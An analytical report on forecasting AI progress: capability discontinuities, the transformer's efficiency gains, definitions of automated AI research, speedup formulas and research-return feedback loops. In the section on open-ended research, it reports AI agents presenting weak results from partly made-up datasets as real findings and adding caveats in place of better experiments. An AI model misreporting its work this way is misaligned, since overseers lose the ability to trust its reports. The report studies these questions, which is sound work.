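Loss still helps predict single skills. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. A developer who has tested one such model therefore knows roughly what to expect from another. But nobody knows which abilities will appear at a loss that no model has reached.

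### What the leading models show

Since 2024, the clearest break in general capability has come from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress. Two separate straight lines fitted three of the measures best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. All three emphasise mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a limit of five attempts, showed no acceleration.

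Epoch AI estimates that scores on its Capabilities Index (ECI) rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. OpenAI's o1-mini, the first reasoning model to top the index, scored 136.6 in September 2024. The previous best score was 130.0, set in June. At 6 points a year, a score of 136.6 would have come a little under a year later than it did. This jump is much smaller than those in ships and explosives, but it fits Grace's pattern of a jump followed by faster progress.

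Companies also began to spend more compute on training by trial and error and on letting models think for longer, so the inputs changed along with the method. Separating the two would require plotting capability against inputs, and the public data for this barely exist. Outsiders therefore mostly can't check whether capability at the frontier rises smoothly with inputs. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no training compute figure for 19 of 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. Only seven models had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

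Weaker evidence comes from how long each top model stays ahead. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. If one company had found a method worth several years of progress and released a model built with it, its lead should have lasted longer.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, is a harder test of the assumption. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported an upward bend in its own version of the ECI and attributed it to specific advances by human researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, found this unsurprising because Mythos is larger than its predecessors and so should be above a trend plotted against time. Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's smaller Opus line, came out soon afterwards and was back on the old trend. Both results fit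 an increase in inputs better than a jump in capability relative to inputs.

Its ability to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks rose much more abruptly. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made the task into a formal test of 250 trials, and Mythos succeeded very reliably. Nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, but it still did better than the older models after Anthropic removed those flaws from the test.

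Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos around seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. So a lead of some months across cybersecurity as a whole included a change from near-total failure to reliable success on one dangerous task. This is very close to the kind of surprise that Shah and colleagues say their plan can't handle. There was an intermediate stage, though, because Epoch AI also scored an early internal version of Mythos that was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and much weaker than the final model. Anthropic could therefore have seen the ability coming, unlike most of the people who had to patch their software.

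### Small changes with large effects

A scaling law holds for a particular method of building models, and a new method can shift the whole curve. Shah and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that a new method would be a discontinuous improvement on the old one.

Yudkowsky's best-known reason for expecting such shifts is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor a few million years ago, and their brains share a basic design, although the human brain is about three times as large. As far as anyone can tell, producing humans didn't take exponentially more natural selection than producing chimpanzees, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon. If an equally modest change to an AI system brought an equally general gain, capability would jump with little increase in compute or research effort.

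The chimpanzee example has weaknesses besides the one Christiano pointed out, that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology. Humans' larger brains and longer childhoods are roughly equivalent to more compute and more data, so part of the difference is ordinary scaling. Much of the rest built up through culture. People with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so a single human's advantage over a chimpanzee was much smaller than the difference between the two species today.

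But the reply about culture is compatible with a threshold. Perhaps a small improvement in language was enough to let knowledge accumulate across generations, and everything else followed. Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing argument for jumps, but answer that other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely jump. That is true, though thresholds were behind several of the largest jumps in Grace's list. Grace adds that an observer could have predicted the missile's jump by watching rockets get faster each year. A threshold is less dangerous if someone is measuring the right kind of progress toward it.

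AI's own history is better evidence than evolution. Gundlach and colleagues studied which inventions made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, and removed newer features from the transformer to see how much each contributed. Most features improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and by about the same amount at every scale, but the benefit of switching from the LSTM to the transformer grew with compute.

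The reason lies in the exponents. If the LSTM's loss above the floor falls as $C^{-s}$ and the transformer's as $C^{-t}$, where $C$ is compute and $t$ is larger than $s$, then the transformer can match an LSTM trained with compute $C$ using less compute by a factor of

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-s/t}$$

The efficiency gain from switching to the transformer grows with compute, without any further invention. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. A later correction to the balance between model size and data added a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that progress looks "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

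*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), led by Ho of Epoch AI, had earlier given a much lower estimate, crediting the transformer with about 20% of the gains from better methods, or nearly two years of progress. The 77-fold figure equals about three years of growth in training compute at the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year. On either estimate, the transformer, the most important invention in the field, falls well short of AI Impacts' ten-year mark. Three years is still a long time in AI, and a safety team that had tested its methods only on LSTMs would have needed a lot of work to catch up.

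The higher estimate is also fragile. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from transformers with at most 29 million parameters to the far larger training runs of 2023. They also admit that a wider search for good settings might have helped the LSTM, a serious possibility given the finding that small models are extremely sensitive to their settings.

If the result holds, it is safer to claim that AI capability rises approximately continuously with compute than with research effort. A method like the transformer makes the curve of capability against compute steeper and may shift it by a few years at the start. Progress relative to research effort is very uneven, because one paper in 2017 achieved more than thousands of others. Research effort is also the input that automation would multiply.

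### Would automated research bring more large changes?

Suppose one in every thousand units of research effort produces a change as important as the transformer, whoever does the work. If AI systems increase the supply of effort tenfold, such changes come ten times as often, though no more often per unit of effort. Progress would be as continuous in effort as before, but the plan built on that continuity would still be at risk, because it works only if surprises are rare in time. A safety team that could handle one such change every eight years would face one about every ten months.

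The assumption would weaken only if AI systems, compared with people, were better at finding large changes than small ones. Evidence from early 2026 suggests the opposite. On an unpublished machine-learning task, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, but outside testers told Anthropic that it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic's staff also made several early claims that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. On inspection, in some of these cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Research of that kind produces many small improvements, which would make progress smoother. However, this evidence covers one model at one moment, and judgement could improve as other abilities have.

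Compute may matter more than talent here. A method whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of such methods as well as their use. A million automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would mostly run small experiments and find small gains that don't depend on scale.

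Lourie and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They used small models and very thorough tuning to answer a question researchers had studied for years: where in a transformer to place the layers that keep its internal numbers in a stable range. One placement worked better as models grew. Their smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip, and the hard part is the tedious work of trying hundreds of settings at each size, which AI systems can do without tiring. If this approach works for larger inventions, automated researchers could find changes like the transformer without many large training runs.

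Those findings might then reach finished models all at once. A company could collect a year's worth of promising methods from small experiments and put them into its next big training run. Improvements overlap, which would make the jump smaller. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, the gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

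## What counts as automated machine-learning research

A surge in research effort could come from AI systems that take over research entirely, or from people working much faster with AI's help. Forecasters often write about the automation of AI research as a single event without saying which they mean or how anyone would know it had happened.

### Meanings of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the usual name for AI that helps to make better AI. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill compared how people use the term. Some, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it whenever AI models help to improve AI models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, has the strictest definition,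 which requires an AI system to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) had already begun under the loosest definition when engineers first used chatbots to write training code. The strictest definition hadn't been met by June, when Favaro and Clark wrote that "we are not there yet". Lambert's definition depends on growth rates, so knowing whether people or AI do the research isn't enough to tell whether it has been met. Progress could slow at a company that had handed all its research to AI, if the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough, and could speed up at a company where people still led the research.

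Cunningham and Whitfill avoid the term for this reason. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), they and their co-authors ask instead whether AI progress could undergo a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

### Automatable, automated and faster

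Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those human researchers make, at equal cost. An AI that matches a researcher but needs computing power that costs ten times her salary doesn't qualify.

Research is automated only when companies hand it over to AI. Regulation or slow adoption could keep people in research jobs long after AI could do them. Managers could also hand work over too early, to systems that do it badly.

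Even full automation doesn't necessarily make research faster. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on researchers and replaces them all with AI systems that do the same work for the same $100 million. The amount of research is the same, so progress continues at the old pace. It speeds up once the AI systems get cheaper or the company buys more of them. If the systems cost a tenth as much, the same budget would pay for ten times the research effort.

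Research can also speed up before AI takes it over. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past while people still set the direction of its research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Milestones on the way to full automation

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the most detailed set of milestones in its forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model separates coding from "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

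| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | With 5% of the company's compute and no human coders, gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Qualifies as an Automated Coder and, with 1% of the compute, has research taste as good as a staff made up entirely of equals of the best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median |
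| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that a company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, expects AI to make the company's engineers about 20 times faster at coding by that point, and the full model gives a median of 32 times.

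These figures are plausible even for an AI that only matches a human team, because AI is better at some coding tasks than at others. By the time it can do the hardest ones as well as people, it will probably do the easier ones far faster than people can. Engineers who keep the hardest tasks for themselves and leave the rest to AI would then get much more done than either could alone.

The definitions are precise but hard to test, because no company is likely to fire its engineers to find out whether it has an Automated Coder. Forecasters have to rely on surveys and benchmarks instead, and their dates have moved a lot. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) based its forecast on a model that did not separate research taste from engineering. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*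 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### Building systems and running experiments

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing and coding experiments, running them, analysing the results, and deciding what to scale up. According to the paper, most benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out the choice of ideas.

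That was true of RE-Bench, released in 2024, which compared AI agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. Newer tests give agents much larger jobs. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had 11 agents build six parts of the process that produces an AI agent. Each agent got minimal starting code, no internet access, 4 to 12 hours, and up to 16 high-end chips. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human-built system on five tasks and roughly matched it on the sixth.

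| Task | Measure | Opus 5.5 | Human-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch | Prediction error (lower is better) | 12.77 | 14.17 |
| Prepare a model for reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards | 0.319 | 0.175 |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | Share of tasks solved | 0.533 | 0.539 |
| Write software to serve a large model | Simulated income per chip-hour | $11.52 | $8.18 |
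| Build the tools around a coding agent | Average task score | 0.468 | 0.438 |
| Share 16 chips among 28 models | Speed and completion score | 0.510 | 0.460 |

Zhou and colleagues average the six ratios into an index on which the human-built systems score 1. Opus 5.5 scored 1.25 and the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have the skills to reach "the singularity", their term for the point when agents can take full charge of AI development.

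The comparison with human-built systems is weaker than it looks, because those systems were public software and published recipes adapted to the test hardware, and no human team spent the same 12 hours trying to beat the agents. Opus 5.5 had probably also seen the public code of some of these systems in training. More than half of its lead on the index comes from one task, preparing a model for reinforcement learning. Still, an agent that builds a working replacement for a mature system in half a day can do most of the engineering in AI research.

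AI systems are also very good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs wouldn't become 52 times faster. But the comparison with the researcher is fair, because both start from the same code.

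In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They came up with hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. Their score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

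### Choosing questions and judging results

AI systems have done much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the model, separate credits for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

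The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. They then tested these ideas on small datasets, some of them made up, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers repeatedly told them what was wrong, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

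Two papers are a small sample, and graders who had spent months on the same question might have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, so a fault in one model or its tools is a less likely explanation. But Opus 5.5 is newer than either model, so part of the contrast with *Singularity-Bench* may be due to a few months of progress. The rest is probably due to the tasks, because an agent that can measure its score can use it to detect a failed approach, while the agents in these projects had to judge that without a score.

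Anthropic tested this kind of judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a person had made a poor choice about what to do next, showed Claude models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI or the human had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time.

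These figures don't show that Mythos is a better researcher than Anthropic's staff. If every moment belonged to one of the two groups, the model would do better overall only if more than two thirds of the human choices were wrong turns. Progress seems quick, however, as the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

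There is less evidence on decisions about what to scale up. In one *Singularity-Bench* task, the agents had to choose data for a round of training, and any trial runs used up part of the same 12 hours. Five of the 11 agents did worse than an equal mix of all the datasets, and four of those would have done better to skip the round. Opus 5.5 did far better than the human recipe. However, a bad choice for a leading company's main training run wastes far more time and computing power than one in this task.

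Favaro and Clark argue that this kind of judgement may matter less than it seems. They write that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI systems already do that work well. Even if AI never developed such judgement, people who only set directions could each steer many more projects.

### Why the last few per cent matter most

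Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI takes over a share $f$ of that work at negligible cost. People still have to spend $100(1-f)$ hours on it, so research speeds up by a factor of

$$\text{speed} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

If AI takes over 50% of the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes 10 times as fast, and at 99% it goes 100 times as fast. This is a case of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much the slow parts of a program limit its overall speed.

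Research speed doubles each time the human share halves, so the same gain in automation increases speed more the later it comes. If $f$ rose by ten percentage points a year, research speed would take five years to double. In the ninth year alone, it would rise from 5 to 10 times its original level.

Automation may not rise in a straight line, though. New technologies often spread along an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow end. For the standard S-curve, the logistic curve, the algebra is simple:

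$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{1}{1-f} = 1 + e^{k(t-t_0)}$$

Here $t$ is time, $t_0$ is the date when AI does half the work, and $k$ sets the pace. Speed minus one then doubles at regular intervals.

The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's forecast also has coding speed minus one growing exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made engineers twice as fast at coding and that the excess over one doubled every five months. The formula converts those speeds into shares of coding time automated:

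| Months after August 2026 | Coding speed | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 50% |
| 5 | 3 times | 67% |
| 10 | 5 times | 80% |
| 15 | 9 times | 89% |
| 20 | 17 times | 94% |

On these estimates, coding would reach 20 times its old speed around May 2028, which would meet Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder. Someone who tracked only the automated share of coding would see it level off in late 2027, while coding speed was nearly doubling every five months.

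The group's full model uses a logistic curve that would pass 100% instead of flattening just below it, because the forecasters expect AI to eventually do every coding task better than people. With this curve, speed minus one takes less and less time to double. The two curves are hard to tell apart from early data because they differ mainly in the last few per cent.

Coding is also only part of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 20 times faster, her work as a whole becomes only 1.9 times as fast. AI progress may speed up by even less, because it also depends on compute. Lifland and colleagues therefore treat a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress as much more significant than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive.

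### Where the formula goes wrong

It's hard to say what $f$, the share of people's former working time that AI has saved, is for a real company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, which would give a fivefold speed-up if code were the whole job. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure that the company gave in September, which would give a speed-up of 1.35 times. Neither percentage measures the working time saved.

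AI also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, a job that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save anyone four years, because no one was going to spend that long on them. If a company counts such work, the share of its work that is automated goes up with no matching gain in speed.

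The formula also leaves out the time people spend giving instructions and checking the results of automated work. If that takes 5% of the time the task used to take, 90% automation makes research 7 times faster instead of 10, and 99% makes it 17 times faster instead of 100. Automating everything except the instructions and checking would make it at most 20 times faster. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

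Researchers also spend time waiting for experiments. If training runs take up a third of a project's schedule and nobody can shorten them, the project can go at most three times as fast. The real limit may be higher, because researchers can sometimes work on something else while they wait.

Under the formula, 90% automation makes research ten times faster however hard the last 10% is. The common objection that the remaining tasks will be the hardest therefore affects only how long $f$ stays at 90%. If AI systems got stuck on choosing questions and interpreting results, research could settle at a much higher speed without accelerating further.

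People can also choose how to spend the time they save. If a researcher used to spend a tenth of her time choosing questions and AI now does the rest of her work, she could run ten times as many projects, or run the same number and think ten times as long about each choice. The formula covers only the first option. The second could be better if research works like the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each step. If AI makes nine of a project's ten steps perfect and people get the last one right 90% of the time, the project has a 90% chance of success, and any further gain has to come from the step that people still do.

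### Whether there is a threshold

The O-ring model also suggests that automation may advance in jumps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) attributes this result in Gans and Goldfarb (2026) to the way people reallocate their time, and derives a similar result from the order of the tasks. Automating one step may save little if a person has to check the result before the next step. The gains come when AI can reliably do several steps in a row.

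Suppose a project has five steps, AI gets each one right with probability $p$, and it repeats failed work at no cost. A researcher can check any result in one hour and never misses a mistake. On average, she spends $5/p$ hours if she checks every step, and $1/p^5$ hours if she checks only the end result and has the AI restart the project after each failure. When $p$ is 60%, checking every step takes 8.3 hours and checking only the end takes 12.9, so she checks every step. The two methods take equal time at about 67%. At 90%, checking only the end takes 1.7 hours and checking every step takes 5.6.

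As the AI gets steadily more reliable, the person's workload falls slowly until she changes her method, and then it falls quickly. The threshold for this change depends on the kind of project. A project with two steps would reach it at 50% reliability, and one with twenty steps at about 85%. A company with many kinds of project would probably see the changes spread out over time, unless a new model passed many thresholds at once.

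Full automation would be a more natural threshold if human work were the only thing that takes time, because the speedup, $1/(1-f)$, would then go to infinity as $f$ approaches 1. But if a third of the original schedule is spent waiting for training runs, moving from 99% to 100% automation of everything else would raise the speed only from 2.94 times to 3, because at 99% the company already spends most of its time waiting for its computers.

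The milestones therefore mark points along a mostly continuous process, and a company that ties its safety rules to "automated AI research" has to choose one of them. How much research speeds up at that point depends on how much time people still have to spend on the work and how long everything else takes.

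## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Good's argument leaves out a race between the size of the research workforce and the difficulty of the next improvement. Economists have had a standard equation for that race since 1995, when Charles Jones used it to explain how research drives economic growth. Ord gives it as

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

For AI, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it rises, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ sets how productive each one is.

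The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort lost when two teams try the same idea or big groups spend time on coordination. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.52, times as fast.

The exponent $\beta$ accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the percentage growth rate:

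$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5, each time efficiency doubles, the percentage growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve falls to $2^{-0.5}$, or about 71%, of what it was.

Once AI systems do all the research, the workforce is the number of copies that the chips can run. Twice the compute runs twice as many copies, and so does twice the efficiency, so $L = CA$, where $C$ now stands for compute. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

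$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If the stock of chips stays fixed and efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 and the harder problems multiply it by 0.71. The product is 1.07, so research goes 7% faster. If $\beta$ were 0.75, the second factor would be 0.59 and research would go 10% slower.

Progress accelerates whenever the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, are above 1. This $r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ord uses $r$ for the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$, but below it always means $\lambda/\beta$. Both quantities are above 1 whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, though their values differ. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.3$, $\lambda/\beta$ is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

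The substitution $L = CA$ is crude because it treats reductions in the compute needed to train models and to run them as the same thing, and because it adds copies without making any of them more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Passing the threshold slowly

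The table shows three versions of the loop with a fixed stock of chips. In each, $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| | $\beta = 0.75$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, $r$ | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 11% longer | 7% shorter | 19% shorter |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 31 months | 6.4 months | 1.8 months |
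| Time for all ten doublings | 16.7 years | 7.5 years | 4.7 years |
| Time until efficiency becomes infinite | Never | 15 years | 5.3 years |

Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last. When that factor is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 0.933, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, all of them together take $12/(1-0.933)$, or about 179 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity would double infinitely many times in a finite period. The runaway date is useful mainly as the latest date by which factors missing from the equation must dominate.

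The middle column shows that passing the threshold can make little difference. Efficiency would rise a thousandfold in ten years at a steady one doubling a year, and in seven and a half years with $r = 1.2$. In the faster case, the first three doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months, a trend that would be very hard to detect in real data.

The speed depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, while $r$ is their ratio. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, sets $\lambda$ to 0.4 and $\beta$ to 0.32 by default for software. That makes $r$ 1.25, higher than in the middle column, but $\lambda - \beta$ is only 0.08. Starting from the same 12-month doubling, the runaway date would be 18.5 years away instead of 15.

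Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if $r$ stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way. One set of numbers that gives this result is $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 2/3$, and efficiency already growing sixfold a year when automation is complete. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, $r$ is still 1.5, but the tenfold speed-up takes two and a half years, so the faster forecast depends on AI researchers hardly ever duplicating each other's work.

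### How researchers estimate the returns

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated research workforce, so the estimates come from years when people did the research. If the number of researchers grows at a constant percentage rate, the growth rate of efficiency eventually becomes constant too. At that point, the boost from added researchers ($\lambda$ times the growth rate of their number) cancels the drag from harder problems ($\beta$ times the growth rate of efficiency). The growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of researchers then equals $\lambda/\beta$, which gives a rough estimate of $r$.

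Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested this shortcut on Stockfish, a chess program whose development is unusually well documented. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests that developers ran on it grew by 23%, which gives an $r$ of 2.4, well above the threshold. But neither series had settled into steady growth. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to 255 measurements, they got a better estimate of 0.83 (standard error 0.15), slightly below the threshold.

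They had much less data for four other kinds of software, usually only one average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who had published on each subject. They then started with very broad assumptions about $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and updated them using the average rate.

| Field | Median $r$ | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (interpreting images) | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
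| Reinforcement learning (attempts needed to learn a task) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and that estimate is weakly supported. Another group had written that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in SAT solving. Erdil and colleagues combined that remark with the familiar two-year doubling of hardware performance to estimate that the algorithms' performance also doubled every two years.

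Later estimates are in the same range. According to Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in 2025 and considered 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range for AI software, after accounting for limited experimental compute. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They adjusted the efficiency figures upwards because research also produces new AI capabilities, then downwards for limited compute. Forethought concluded that software alone had about an even chance of sustaining acceleration. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues use comes from central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three branches of AI research.

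These numbers agree partly because Forethought and *GATE* both start from Erdil and colleagues' results. They may also share a bias. Erdil and colleagues warn that a count of researchers leaves out the growing amount of compute used in experiments. If some of the progress came from that compute, crediting all the progress to researchers makes the estimate too high for a workforce with a fixed stock of chips.

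Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem in productivity data for the whole US economy. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily from 1948 to 2014 that the 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$. Erdil and colleagues couldn't even rule out that research effort, as measured, had no effect.

The two exponents are just as hard to separate in AI. For computer vision, the 90% interval is 0.29 to 6.02 for $\lambda$ and 0.22 to 4.05 for $\beta$. The historical data therefore provide a little evidence about whether automated research would accelerate, and almost none about how quickly.

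### Loops that strengthen each other

The software loop runs alongside others, through chip design and the money that AI earns. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the condition under which many connected loops produce explosive growth.

In the method Cunningham and colleagues describe, an economist lists everything that accumulates, such as algorithmic efficiency, chips and data, and fills in a table of elasticities. Each elasticity is the percentage by which one item's rate of improvement rises when the level of that item or another rises by 1%. Growth keeps accelerating if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

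In an example with invented numbers, making software 1% better speeds up software research by 0.8% and chip research by 0.3%. Making chips 1% better speeds up chip research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Each field's percentage growth would slow on its own, because a 1% improvement speeds up its research by only 0.8%. But when both become 1% better, research in both speeds up by 1.1%. The dominant eigenvalue is therefore 1.1, and the pair's growth accelerates.

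The loop speeds up only if each field helps the other. If better chips did nothing for software research, the eigenvalue would be 0.8 however much software helped the chip designers. When each field's effect on itself is 0.8, the product of the two cross-effects must exceed $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 0.04, for the eigenvalue to exceed 1. In the example the product is 0.09.

In the same paper, Chan and colleagues also report that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks resist automation. Forethought had earlier used a simpler rule, adding up the values of $r$ for the separate loops. It put $r$ for chip technology at around 4, far above its figure for software, and gave the two loops together about a 75% chance of sustaining acceleration. With robots building the chip factories as well, its estimate rose to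 about 90%.

A loop can also run through money, without any new ideas. More capable AI earns more, the income pays for more training compute, and the compute makes AI more capable. This is already happening to some extent, although investors still fund much of AI companies' spending. Cunningham and colleagues leave the wider economic loops out when they quantify the present situation, because those loops are slower than the software loop.

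### Fifteen per cent per point

For software alone, Cunningham and colleagues consider how a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency changes the rate of improvement. The next improvement may be harder to find, but more capable AI does more of the research. If the rate rises by more than 1% in total, acceleration is self-sustaining. In the fully automated Jones model, the two effects are $1-\beta$ and $\lambda$, so the condition is again $\lambda > \beta$. The 1% condition also applies to a company where people still do part of the research.

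To apply it, they rearrange the condition into a product of three quantities:

$$r \times \frac{\text{growth in research effort}}{\text{one ECI point}} \times \frac{\text{ECI points}}{\text{unit rise in } \log A} > 1$$

They set the first quantity, $r$, to 1, because algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year while staff and experimental compute had also roughly tripled. The third is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of log compute, based on the trend in Epoch AI's data. The second must then be at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

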